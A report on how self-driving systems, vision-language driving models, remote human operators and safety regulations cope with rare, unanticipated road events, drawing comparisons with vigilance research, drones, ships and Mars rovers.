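The chipmaker NVIDIA's Alpamayo models go further by producing both a written reason and a path. The company's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the first of them. A vision-language model receives recent images from several cameras and the car's own recent movement, and writes a short explanation, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." A second network then uses the explanation and the images to produce a path for about the next six seconds. NVIDIA first trained the model on explanations linked to recorded driving decisions, then used rewards to improve the explanations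 and make the paths agree with them.

On difficult cases, the model planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that produced only paths. In road tests it responded in 99 milliseconds. A car moving at 20 metres a second travels about two metres in that time. Reasoning in words can therefore be fast enough for driving if the model is small and the explanation is short.

The latest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with about 10 billion in earlier versions. NVIDIA (2026) trained it on roughly 115,000 hours of driving video and 3.7 million written explanations. The company describes the Alpamayo models as teachers that run in the cloud, not in vehicles, and expects developers to use them to train smaller models for the car. The ride-hailing company Bolt has chosen Alpamayo for at least 25,000 Lucid robotaxis in Europe,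 but the project will start with data collection in Madrid in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*).

### How well do they handle rare events?

Ordinary recordings are a poor test because nearly all of them show ordinary driving. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) therefore assembled 4,021 clips of rare situations from Waymo's driving logs. In one batch of 6.4 million miles, automatic rules and a multimodal language model flagged 6,888 miles as unusual, and people kept about 30% of that selection, or roughly 0.03% of the total. Raters then scored three possible paths from 0 to 10 at a critical moment in each clip, and a model scores higher the closer its path is to one they rated highly. This is fairer than comparing the model's path with the recorded car's, since there may be several reasonable responses to an event such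 as falling furniture.

But the search used eleven categories, including construction, cyclists, debris and special vehicles, and it relied on labels from Waymo's existing software, so events that the software couldn't represent would be hard to find. A category for hand-picked clips and another for leftovers reduce the problem, but even a collection of rare events partly reflects what people thought to look for.

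NVIDIA reports that its Alpamayo 2 Super model scored 79.2 on LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes, and ranked first of 37 models. It also reports that the model scored 0.433 on a benchmark that tests reasoning about rare scenes, below the 0.502 scored by GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model. This is some evidence that broad knowledge matters more than driving practice for understanding unusual events, although GPT-5.5 only had to answer questions, not drive.

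A driving model can score well without much general knowledge. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a camera-only model with 68 million parameters, less than 1% of the size of Alpamayo 1.5. The model trained in under a day and beat Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's own simulator. A good score in that simulator is therefore weak evidence that a model has general knowledge, such as what a flood is.

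Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to this report's question in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*. They generated videos of a car responding either properly or badly to an odd scene. In some, the car brakes for a stop sign printed on a billboard, and in others it drives over a fire hose in use. They gave a vision-language model the start of each clip and had it output what the car should do. They then gave it a description of what the car had done and had it assess whether the two matched.

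The monitor judged 83.0% of 235 clips correctly. In a variant with nearly the same accuracy, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 cases in which the car ignored a real hazard, so it did worst on the failure it would most need to catch. The prompt told the model to distinguish real hazards from pictures of them, which probably helped with billboards but does not help it detect that the car has overlooked a hose.

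### Delay, invented hazards and small objects

The variant took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor. A car at 20 metres a second travels more than 900 metres in that time, so a monitor this slow could review recordings but could not stop a car in time. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) treats fitting reasoning models into a car's computer as a task developers still face.

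Models also flag hazards that aren't there. "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate," Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo told Axios, adding that a car has no refresh button. The monitor tested by Adejumo and colleagues raised a false alarm on 15 of the 125 clips (12%) in which the car behaved properly. Those scenes were deliberately strange, so the rate should be lower on ordinary streets. At 12%, though, a monitor that checked a clip every ten seconds would raise about 43 false alarms an hour.

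Small and distant objects are hard for these models to recognise because the models usually work on reduced images. If an image 832 pixels wide covers 60 degrees, a box 30 centimetres wide and 50 metres away spans a third of a degree, or about five pixels. Adejumo and colleagues found that enlarging images of that width by half raised accuracy from 61.1% to 73.6% on 72 clips. Enlarging adds no information, so the model had been failing to use details already in the image.

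Results also depend on how developers word the question. The same model caught 59 of the 110 badly handled scenes when asked a single question about the whole clip. When asked separately what the car should do and whether it did so, it caught 85, though false alarms rose from 9 to 15. Sinha and colleagues had found something similar with GPT-4, which recognised 65% of dangerous anomalies when it answered immediately and 89% when it first considered each object. Developers can choose the best wording for the events in their tests, but they cannot know whether it will also work best for events they haven't thought of.

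How developers represent the scene also matters. In a simulated city, Sinha and colleagues tried a fast check that worked directly on camera images. It wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary scenes when the stored recordings came from the same streets as the test. That rose to 57% when the recordings came from other streets, because the test streets looked different even though nothing unusual was happening.

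### When the reasons and the path disagree

If a model writes "slow down for the flooded lane", an engineer might assume that the car will slow down and that the water is the reason. Two groups tested these assumptions in 2026.

In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) collected a thousand unusual scenarios, including road closures, accidents and bad weather. They checked whether the path each model produced matched the steering and acceleration it described. Depending on the model, the path left out at least one described action in 50% to 97% of scenarios. They also scored each path from 0 to 10, where 0 is a crash, 4 is a safe path that ignores the route instruction, and 10 is expert-like driving. The table gives their results for four driving models.

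| Model | Path matches every stated action | Path score | Path score without the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 14.0% | 5.06 | 5.10 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 15.9% | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| OneVL | 39.1% | 3.91 | 3.85 |
| AutoVLA | 28.6% | 3.13 | 3.30 |

Requiring a model's path to match every action it states is a strict standard. When actions are counted individually, 56% of those Alpamayo 2 stated appeared in its path. The last column is more informative because it shows that removing the reasoning hardly changed how well any of these models drove.

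Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models nevertheless handle rare scenarios better than models without reasoning. The average scores of the models without reasoning ranged from 2.74 to 3.52. Three of the four reasoning models in the table scored higher than that, but AutoVLA scored lower than two of the models without reasoning. The models also differ in size and training data. The Alpamayo models did just as well with their reasoning removed, so their advantage probably comes from what they learned in training rather than from writing out their reasoning.

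Eight of the ten models in the study described a better response in words than the one they carried out. Their scores rose when the researchers used a simple formula to turn the stated actions directly into movement. The other two, both Alpamayo models, drove worse when their stated plans were followed.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, changed the meaning of the models' reasoning, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the path moved. For Alpamayo 1.5, the most responsive model, the largest average shift was about a fifth of the shift from blanking out the cameras. When its unedited reasoning called for a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. Part of this may come from the measurement,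 since a small nudge to the left on a road that bends right can still end on the right. AutoVLA's path matched its reasoning in 187 of 202 scenes from a different set.

A written explanation therefore does not reliably explain why the car drives as it does. Developers could compare the explanation with the path while the car is driving, and *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) provides 150 examples from Alpamayo 1.5 for testing such checks. A mismatch would at least be a reason to slow down, but the check cannot catch an event missing from both.

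### What would count as understanding?

A model can answer correctly about a rare event because its training data included a nearly identical one. The truck carrying traffic lights came from a documented failure, as did 42 of the 112 scenarios that Adejumo and colleagues wrote. Accounts of such failures are on the web, so later models may have been trained on them. Better evidence would come from events that happened after a model's training ended, or that testers invented and kept private.

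Tests should also show the same familiar object in scenes that call for different responses. A vehicle can ignore a hose coiled on a fire engine, but it should stop for the same hose lying full of water across the lane. A model that has only linked hoses with stopping will wrongly stop for the coiled one. Adejumo and colleagues did part of this by pairing each scene with both a good and a bad response, so the monitor couldn't succeed just by recognising that a scene was odd.

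In another test, Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model's explanation had cited as the reason, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. None of the new explanations described the erased object as present, which is good evidence that the explanations depend on the images. It doesn't show that the model understands why the object matters. To test that, researchers could leave the hose in place, remove the water, the firefighters and the fire engine, and check whether the model still stops.

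The most demanding questions concern things that no camera shows, such as a fallen rider whom a driver infers from a riderless horse. *nuReasoning* (2026), a collection of 20,000 clips of rare driving situations, includes questions about what would happen if something in the scene were different. Many other tests are less demanding. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which presents a vision-language model for driving, criticizes existing benchmarks for asking either for details such as the exact number of pedestrians or for a general description of the scene. A model can do both well without working out what is dangerous.

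A convincing test would also have to score the model's path as well as its answer, and include enough ordinary driving to count false alarms. Otherwise a model could pass by writing good explanations that don't match its path, or by stopping for everything.

Even then, recall and understanding differ in degree, since people also reason from similar cases. To measure the difference, researchers could rank the test events by how closely they resemble anything in the training data. If performance drops sharply as the resemblance decreases, the model was mostly recalling, whereas a slow decline means it is combining what it knows in new ways, as the driver does with the horse. Outsiders can't run this test on Alpamayo, because NVIDIA has released the models but not the 115,000 hours of training video.

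## Can remote operators notice what the vehicle misses?

Neither anomaly detectors nor models with general knowledge reliably catch unusual events, so robotaxi companies also use remote operators. Most of these operators provide remote assistance, which means they advise the software or confirm its choices while it continues driving. They know what a fire hose or a police signal means, but in most fleets they look at a car only after its software sends a request, which happens only when the software has detected that something is unclear.

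Suppose a car comes to a street that police have closed with tape. If the software detects the tape but can't determine which side is closed, it sends a request, and a person settles the matter within seconds. If the tape returns too few laser points to count as an object, the software has nothing to ask about. The car drives through, and the assistant who would have recognised the tape at a glance is busy with another car. The chance that a remote person puts things right is therefore

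P(correct help) = P(request | event) × P(correct answer | request)

If the software requests help in 30% of the events it was not built to detect, remote operators who answer 99% of requests correctly would resolve 29.7% of those events, and operators who made no mistakes would resolve 30%.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven autonomous vehicle companies how their remote staff work. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, respond to triggers from the trucks. Tesla wrote that its staff do not connect to vehicles at will, and Waymo wrote that its agents "are not passively monitoring" the cars. Waymo's software also sends requests in some unclear situations that it could handle alone. This lets people see more events, but the software still has to register that the situation is unclear.

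### What remote staff see and may do

A Waymo agent can watch live pictures from the car's exterior cameras, rewind them, and look at a three-dimensional drawing of what the software has detected. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of cones in an unusual arrangement, where the software might send the agent a question about which lane they close. The agent can answer, tell the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path. The software can follow or reject the advice. Waymo's agents cannot steer a moving car. Tesla's agents can take direct control as a last resort, but only once the car has slowed to 2 mph or less, and they can then drive it at no more than 10 mph.

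In principle, an agent who opens the camera pictures to answer a question about cones could also notice smoke behind them. The drawing would not help, because it leaves out whatever the software missed. The agent also has a specific question to answer, usually within seconds, and people with a task often overlook what lies outside it, as the basketball experiment showed. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the seven companies' replies, states that every company refused to disclose how often its staff intervene. The companies have therefore published no figures on how often staff point out something the software did not ask about.

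Even a drop in requests would be hard to interpret. Motional, another robotaxi developer, told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. It credits better lane changing and avoidance, which is plausible. But software that stopped registering such obstacles, or became wrongly confident about them, would also send fewer requests.

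People at the scene can also raise the alarm. Early on 1 March 2026, a Waymo car attempting a U-turn near a mass shooting in Austin stopped sideways across the road and blocked an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a bystander quickly concluded that somebody needed to get into the car. A police officer scanned a code on the car's side to reach Waymo's staff, climbed in and drove it to a parking garage. The ambulance found another route, and the episode lasted under three minutes by Waymo's account. The remote staff helped the officer take over, but it was the people in the street who recognized the urgency.

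### A correct question and a wrong answer

In the Austin school-bus case, the software requested help, but the remote agent, whom the NTSB places in Novi, Michigan, wrongly answered "No". It was daylight, the weather was clear, and the bus had strobing red lights and two extended stop arms. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent made the mistake. Four other vehicles had already driven past the bus, so the agent may have thought its signals were off, but this is a guess.

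Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or saw an outdated picture. Neither explanation is likely. Waymo's agents with foreign licences work in the Philippines, and the delay to its American centres is typically about 150 milliseconds, far too short for the stop arms to have changed.

The office also asks why the car followed the advice, since all seven companies had given assurances that their software would reject dangerous suggestions. Waymo's letter gives an example of a successful rejection, in which a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The software had detected that cyclist itself, but in Austin it asked for help because it could not resolve the question, so it had little to check the answer against. Requiring two agents to agree would catch some slips, but it would take longer, and the same misleading scene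 might fool both. NHTSA's new review of the school-bus recall, which Coglianese reported, also covers the causes of the later violations, so it may show how many began with a wrong answer from a remote agent.

Remote staff have a clearer role after a collision. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car braked from 17 mph but still hit a student, who had minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. The NTSB reports that an agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. In its letter, however, Waymo describes software that will pull over after a collision with or without confirmation from staff. Cruise's robotaxi dragged a woman along the road while pulling over, and the letter does not explain how Waymo's software would make sure no one is under the car.

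### When every car needs help at once

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a person a confirmation request. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many confirmation requests came at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

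A backlog can grow quickly even when there are normally more than enough agents. Suppose ten agents can each handle two requests a minute, 20 in total, and the cars normally send ten. If a power failure raises that to 30, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait 15 minutes. Waiting cars also block others, which may then send their own requests.

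Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the number of agents on duty at about 70, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That staffing makes sense if cars request help independently and each needs only a few seconds of it now and then. But one large event can leave hundreds of cars needing help at once. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some robotaxis were blocking others that day. Staff might have had to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately.

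Waymo paused its service and had the cars pull over. It has since begun giving the software information about regional power failures so that the cars can cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue for remote help in the next power failure, but only by letting the software handle that kind of event without a person. After an earthquake, the cars might again all need help at once, for a reason nobody has prepared them for.

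### Why not watch all the time?

A remote operator who watches continuously doesn't have to wait for the vehicle to request help. But people are bad at watching for rare events, as Uber's safety operator in Tempe was, even though she watched the road directly for most of the drive.

Research on this began with the psychologist Norman Mackworth. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, he set out in 1943 to learn why British radar operators aboard aircraft were missing German submarines. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and report when it occasionally made a double step. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review the research since his first publication in 1948. Mackworth found a reliable decline in detection after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break, or feedback on performance reduced or removed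 the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% during 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

Psychologists disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory separates two possibilities with a measure of sensitivity called d′:

d′ = z(share of real events reported) − z(share of ordinary moments reported by mistake)

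The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A watcher whose sensitivity falls gets worse at telling real events from ordinary moments. A watcher who becomes more cautious can tell them apart as well as before but needs stronger evidence to report anything. A watcher who looks away or daydreams takes in nothing from the display. The invented figures below show how each of these could lower detection from 84% to 69%.

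| Watcher | Real events reported | False reports | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 2.3% | 3.0 |
| Later, more cautious | 69% | 0.6% | 3.0 |
| Later, less sensitive | 69% | 2.3% | 2.5 |
| Later, not looking 18% of the time | 69% | 1.9% | 2.6 |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart in an experiment, which is one reason the argument has lasted so long. Early experiments by Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory suggested caution as the cause, while others using a clock task found a loss of sensitivity. Some researchers reconciled these results by proposing that sensitivity falls mainly when things to judge appear in quick succession, but Klein and Feltmate note that this proposal has also been challenged recently. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and say its cause is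 still an open question.

The right remedy depends on the cause. Rest should help people who have stopped looking, but watchers who have become cautious may need a reason to report doubtful cases, and rare targets discourage this. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people looked for rows of disks in which one disk was slightly larger than the others. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%, and people reported a smaller proportion of these rows when they were rarer.

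A rate of two per cent would be extraordinarily high on the road. Waymo's school-bus fault led to about one citation every 1.2 million miles. Someone watching one car that averaged 15 mph would wait about 78,000 hours for such an event, or 39 years of full-time work. Many other odd things would happen in that time, but the car would handle most of them. Each success would give the watcher another reason not to worry. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes the result as long disengagement followed by an abrupt demand for rapid intervention.

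A company could insert staged hazards into the pictures operators watch, as airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Operators would then have more to find and would get the feedback that helped in Mackworth's experiments. But someone would have to think of the hazards first, so operators would mostly practice spotting events that people had already anticipated.

Work schedules differ widely between companies. May Mobility gives its remote staff ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks. Mackworth's results suggest that even 75 minutes is too long for continuous watching. But these staff respond to requests, and each request is the kind of interruption that restores attention.

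### Delay, narrow views and several vehicles

A remote operator also gets less information than a driver. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operation at road works, lists delay and the lack of sound and physical sensation among the main difficulties. A driver may hear a siren before seeing the ambulance, or feel the road surface change. Zoox says its staff can receive audio from the car's microphones as well as images, so a company can supply some of the missing information.

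Companies told Markey's office that their one-way delays average about 100 to 300 milliseconds, with worst cases of up to half a second. These delays are short compared with a person's reaction time. Suppose someone had been watching the robotaxi's cameras during the San Francisco crash of 2023, with a delay of 150 milliseconds in each direction, and took three seconds to react when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. A command to stop would have reached the robotaxi 3.3 seconds after the Nissan's impact, which is 0.4 seconds too late to prevent the robotaxi from hitting her but 1.4 seconds before it moved off and began to drag her. To prevent the dragging, the watcher would have needed both the right camera view and the authority to keep the car stopped.

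Having the right picture on the screen requires many operators. Waymo's cars drove about four million miles a week in February 2026. At an average of 15 mph, roughly 1,600 cars would be on the road at any moment. Watching each one would take a separate person, and Waymo had 70 agents. Giving each person several cars reduces the number of people needed, but also the chance of noticing anything brief. If someone looks at four cars in turn for five seconds each, an event visible for three seconds has only a 40% chance of overlapping with a look at that car, and many of those overlaps last a fraction of a second. A fire that burns for a minute would appear in at least two looks.

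The armed forces have wanted one person to supervise several unmanned vehicles for years. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, reported that an attempt to have crews control several Predator drones had limited success, and that control systems were already strained by supporting one vehicle at a time. Adding software to watch the vehicles gives the supervisor one more system to watch. Emergencies increase the number of operators needed. *Introducing ROADS* cites the question of how many extra operators a centre needs when one of N vehicles requires someone's full attention, since the other N − 1 still need supervision.

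### Searching from a drone

Drones allow a closer comparison between software and people because the sole purpose of many flights is to find something. In *On the Automation of Intelligence, Sensing, and Reconnaissance Systems*, Schaffner (2016) contrasts finding out whether there is a vehicle at a certain place with finding out what is going on there. Automation suits the first task because the target is defined in advance. Schaffner argued that the second needs people because nobody can list everything that might turn out to matter. His statement that computers simply cannot deal with such open-ended scenes is out of date now that vision-language models can describe them, but software still does best when it is looking for a predefined target.

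Software is very good at some defined searches. *Search and rescue with airborne optical sectioning* (Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber, 2020) describes a drone search for people hidden under trees, where someone watching ordinary thermal video would see mostly treetops. The drone took thermal pictures from many positions, and software aligned them on the forest floor and combined them. Leaves and branches appeared in a different place in each picture and blurred away, while a person on the ground stayed sharp. A detector working on the combined pictures found 93% of the people, and 96% of its detections were correct.

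*Visual-Based Person Detection for Search-and-Rescue with UAS* (Gotovac, Zelenika and colleagues, 2020) compared a neural network with experts on images of more open country, taken during simulated missions of the kind that Croatia's mountain rescuers fly. The network found a larger share of the people than an expert did, but experts were more accurate when they examined images that the network had already marked. For a specified target, it therefore makes sense to let software search and have people check what it finds.

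The rescuers also search such images for any usable trace of a missing person, which could be a dropped glove, a slide mark on a scree slope or a tent in an odd place. A network trained to find people isn't trained to mark these traces, so an expert who looks only at its marks will miss them. People add most by looking at the pictures that the software left unmarked.

Murphy argues in *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies* that many disaster missions exist to give people a live presence at a distance. An emergency manager may want to look at a damaged bridge, then the road behind it, then something nobody had thought of before take-off. Better autonomy would not remove the person from such a mission, because the mission exists so that the person can look around.

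Murphy's own deployments show how these people make mistakes. Her organisation, the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue, flew small drones at the Kilauea eruption in Hawaii in May 2018, where the crews slept little, often wore respirators and worked beside deafening explosions. One crew had to fly a routine mapping mission three times because the drone did not record its pictures correctly, probably because of a setup mistake. Another pilot had to work out why a drone would only hover, which was because nobody had reset an altitude limit from an earlier flight. After Hurricane Michael that October, two crews mapped overlapping areas, and their drones flew at the same height in the same place. The more experienced crew noticed and changed altitude, but it is unclear whether the other crew ever noticed.

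Most of these were mistakes in operating the drone, so they are weak evidence about how well people notice things on video. But operating takes attention away from looking. As an example of the value of teamwork, Murphy cites experiments in which two people using one ground robot were nine times better at finding a victim than one person alone. One likely reason is that one person can watch while the other operates the robot.

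### The look-out at sea

Rule 5 of the 1972 international regulations on collisions at sea requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times, by sight, hearing and all other available means, so as to make a full appraisal of the situation and the risk of collision. The rule does not list what to look for. International watchkeeping standards add that a look-out must be able to give the task full attention and must not take on other duties that could interfere with it. This precaution fits the research on inattentional blindness.

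A ship with nobody aboard can send pictures, radar and sound to a control centre on land. Whether that satisfies Rule 5 depends on whether "sight and hearing" must belong to a person. The rule places the duty on the vessel, which leaves room for either reading. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, has drawn up a separate code for autonomous ships, voluntary at first, with a mandatory version planned for 2032. The code sets goals for each function and largely leaves the means open, so in principle cameras and microphones could be used to keep a lookout. It also makes a human master responsible for every such ship, who may be ashore but must have the means to intervene when necessary.

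A remote operator has to notice a problem before intervening. If the master ashore waits for an alarm from the ship's software, none will come for a half-sunken container that the software does not detect, just as with the robotaxi and the tape. Ships usually allow more time than a robotaxi does. A ship travelling at 15 knots takes 20 minutes to reach something five nautical miles ahead, so a person who checks the pictures every few minutes could still notice a drifting boat and act. But the container may be visible only from a few hundred metres, and at that speed the ship covers 300 metres in about 39 seconds.

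### Noticing on Mars

Nobody can supervise a Mars rover live, because a radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel one way. Scientists usually send a day's instructions in advance and look at the pictures afterwards. After driving to a new place, the rover would have to wait for them to choose what to examine there.

NASA's Curiosity rover avoids some of this waiting with software called AEGIS. It finds rocks in a picture by tracing their outlines, measures properties such as size and brightness, and ranks the rocks by criteria that scientists have chosen. It then aims the rover's laser instrument at the best match. Francis, Estlin and colleagues (2017) reported in *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* that, over 2.5 kilometres of driving through new terrain, AEGIS chose the most desired kind of material more than 93% of the time, against about 24% expected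 without such targeting. AEGIS works well for targets that scientists have specified, but it gives a low rank to a strange object that does not match their criteria, even if a geologist would find it interesting.

Novelty detection picks out whatever differs from earlier pictures. Kerner, Wagstaff and colleagues (2020) tested it as a way to direct the attention of scientists on Earth, who have limited time to examine new pictures before planning the rover's next day. They compared four kinds of method on images from one of Curiosity's cameras, which records more colours than the eye can see. One method, the autoencoder, compresses a picture and reconstructs it, so anything unlike the training pictures comes out badly. Some autoencoders were better at finding unusual shapes and textures, and others at finding unusual colours. The researchers concluded that the best method depends on the kind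 of novelty sought, so developers still have to make some guess at what the surprise will look like.

Those scientists still make discoveries that no software was built to detect. On 30 May 2024 Curiosity drove over a rock and cracked it open, and pictures showed yellow crystals inside. They turned out to be pure sulphur, which no mission had found on Mars before. The delay did no harm because the rock stayed where it was. But if a wheel starts sinking into soft sand, the rover's own software has to stop it, because a command from Earth would arrive too late.

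### Which events can a remote person catch?

A remote operator can notice something the vehicle has missed only if the images arrive without the vehicle having to detect the event first. The event must also last long enough for the operator to look, understand and act, and the operator must have enough attention to spare. Disaster drones and Mars rovers often meet these conditions, but a robotaxi approaching a row of cones at 60 mph does not. Most robotaxi staff also see no images until the software sends a request.

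As a compromise, companies could have an anomaly detector call a person whenever a scene looks unfamiliar. Whether staff could cope depends on how often it raises false alarms. In the earlier calculation, a detector that searched only the road and tracked what it found raised one false alarm per car every 22 hours if its errors were independent. Across 1,600 cars, that makes about 73 an hour, or roughly one per agent for Waymo's 70 agents. If a tenth of the errors persisted from frame to frame, each car would raise 18 an hour, and every agent would face a new false alarm about every nine seconds. Agents would soon start dismissing them. Even if false alarms were rare enough to manage, the detector would miss the crowd running from a doorway.

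Remote staff may be more useful for protecting the cars that follow. Someone who recognised the first car's mistake near Burlingame could have closed those lanes to the others, and would have had minutes rather than seconds to do it. A sudden cluster of requests from one district is also evidence that something has happened there, even if no car has identified it. But applying one agent's judgement to the whole fleet would also spread any mistake. In Austin, an agent's wrong "No" sent one car past a school bus, and sharing that answer would have sent every car behind it past the bus too.

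## How can developers estimate the events they have not listed?

Detectors, general models and remote operators each miss some unusual events, so developers have to judge whether the events that all three miss are rare enough to accept. To do this, they have to estimate how often events that nobody has thought of will happen. Safety standards address the problem by requiring companies to keep searching for gaps. Statistics can also help, because past surprises give some indication of how many are still to come.

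### Why no list is complete

No list of events can cover every combination of familiar objects. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes two scenes that each contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. In one, a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, so a car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and then go. In the other, a construction worker is holding the pole, and the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any decent training set includes all three objects, but the right action depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

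Koopman was once driving toward a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it. He slowed down because something looked odd, then saw that the dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash he couldn't see. If he had driven between them, his car would have caught the leash. Developers would probably not think to list that scene in advance.

Developers can miss common things too. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included no rain or construction zones. Koopman therefore calls something an edge case if the training data underrepresent it, even if it is common on the road.

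Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel (2024), in *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles*, began with a database of 588 crash reports, but their first sample clustered around a few causes. They added cases from news headlines and personal experience, such as an aeroplane landing on a highway, and sorted everything into 15 classes. They point out that lists based purely on data leave out events that might happen but haven't yet. They also accept that nobody can classify an element before identifying it. A broad enough class will include almost any new event, but broader classes give engineers less help in deciding what to test.

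### What the safety standards ask

The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a camera losing power. ISO 21448, which covers "safety of the intended functionality", deals with failures that occur without such a malfunction, as when Uber's software failed to predict that a pedestrian would cross the road. *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, by Madala and Do, describes the standard's four areas, based on the 2019 version. The examples in this table are invented.

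| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car ahead brakes, and the software copes | The software drives into deep water |
| Unknown | An untested carnival float that the software would avoid anyway | An untested way of closing a road that the software would ignore |

Engineers aim to enlarge the known, non-hazardous area and shrink both hazardous ones. They first discover an unknown hazardous scenario and then change the design so that it is no longer hazardous. The change can fail, as when Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again after the June update. Engineers can also make some scenarios safe without discovering them. For example, a car that slows down whenever a scene is unclear will handle some road closures that nobody has tested.

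Whether a scenario is "known" depends on whose knowledge is meant. Madala and Do note that engineers, the vehicle and each of its networks can lack different knowledge. Uber's operators knew about jaywalkers, but the software had no jaywalking goal. Adding a scenario to the engineers' files therefore doesn't add it to the vehicle's software.

UL 4600, a standard written mainly by Koopman, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. It also requires feedback loops to track unknowns after the vehicle is on the road. For example, a company might claim that its cars stay out of closed freeway lanes and commit to counting how often they enter them. If the count exceeded a set limit, the claim would fail and engineers would have to reconsider the design.

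Neither standard requires a company to identify every unknown. According to Madala and Do, they focus on showing that unknowns are rare and on learning from them as they occur. That is sensible, but it is easier to argue convincingly about hazards that have already been identified. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, complain that the terminology of industry standards still emphasises specifically identified hazards.

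### What regulators require

In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, in two legal forms. UN Regulation 185 binds the countries that apply it, which should include Japan and European Union members. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a non-binding template for a wider group that includes the United States and China.

Officials expect Regulation 185 to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the regulation on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

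Under both sets of rules, a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the manufacturer does this with a safety case, and regulators audit its scenario analysis to check that it covers "reasonably foreseeable conditions". After the vehicles go on sale, the manufacturer must monitor them and report significant safety events. The UN's 2021 rules for motorway systems were much closer to a list. They set performance requirements for three types of event, as *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* describes.

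Much will depend on what counts as reasonably foreseeable, which Cruise's staff and Koopman disagreed about after the San Francisco crash. An auditor who accepts descriptions as narrow as the staff's will find that very little was foreseeable. According to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, the UN bodies have since produced a guidance document, dated 13 November 2026, and set up a task force on exchanging information about scenarios. Such exchanges could let one company prepare for events that only another company has encountered.

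The United States has no federal safety standard for automated driving. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates defects once the vehicles are on the road, as Consumer Reports (2026) explained in comments to the agency. NHTSA now plans to define "behavioral competencies" and tests for them. The federal regulatory agenda, published by the Office of Management and Budget, scheduled a first request for comments for October 2026, so a binding rule is unlikely soon.

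The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants tests objective enough for a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle passes, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Such tests must specify each event beforehand. They would work for school buses and rows of cones, which have caused much of the trouble so far, but not for events the test writers didn't think of.

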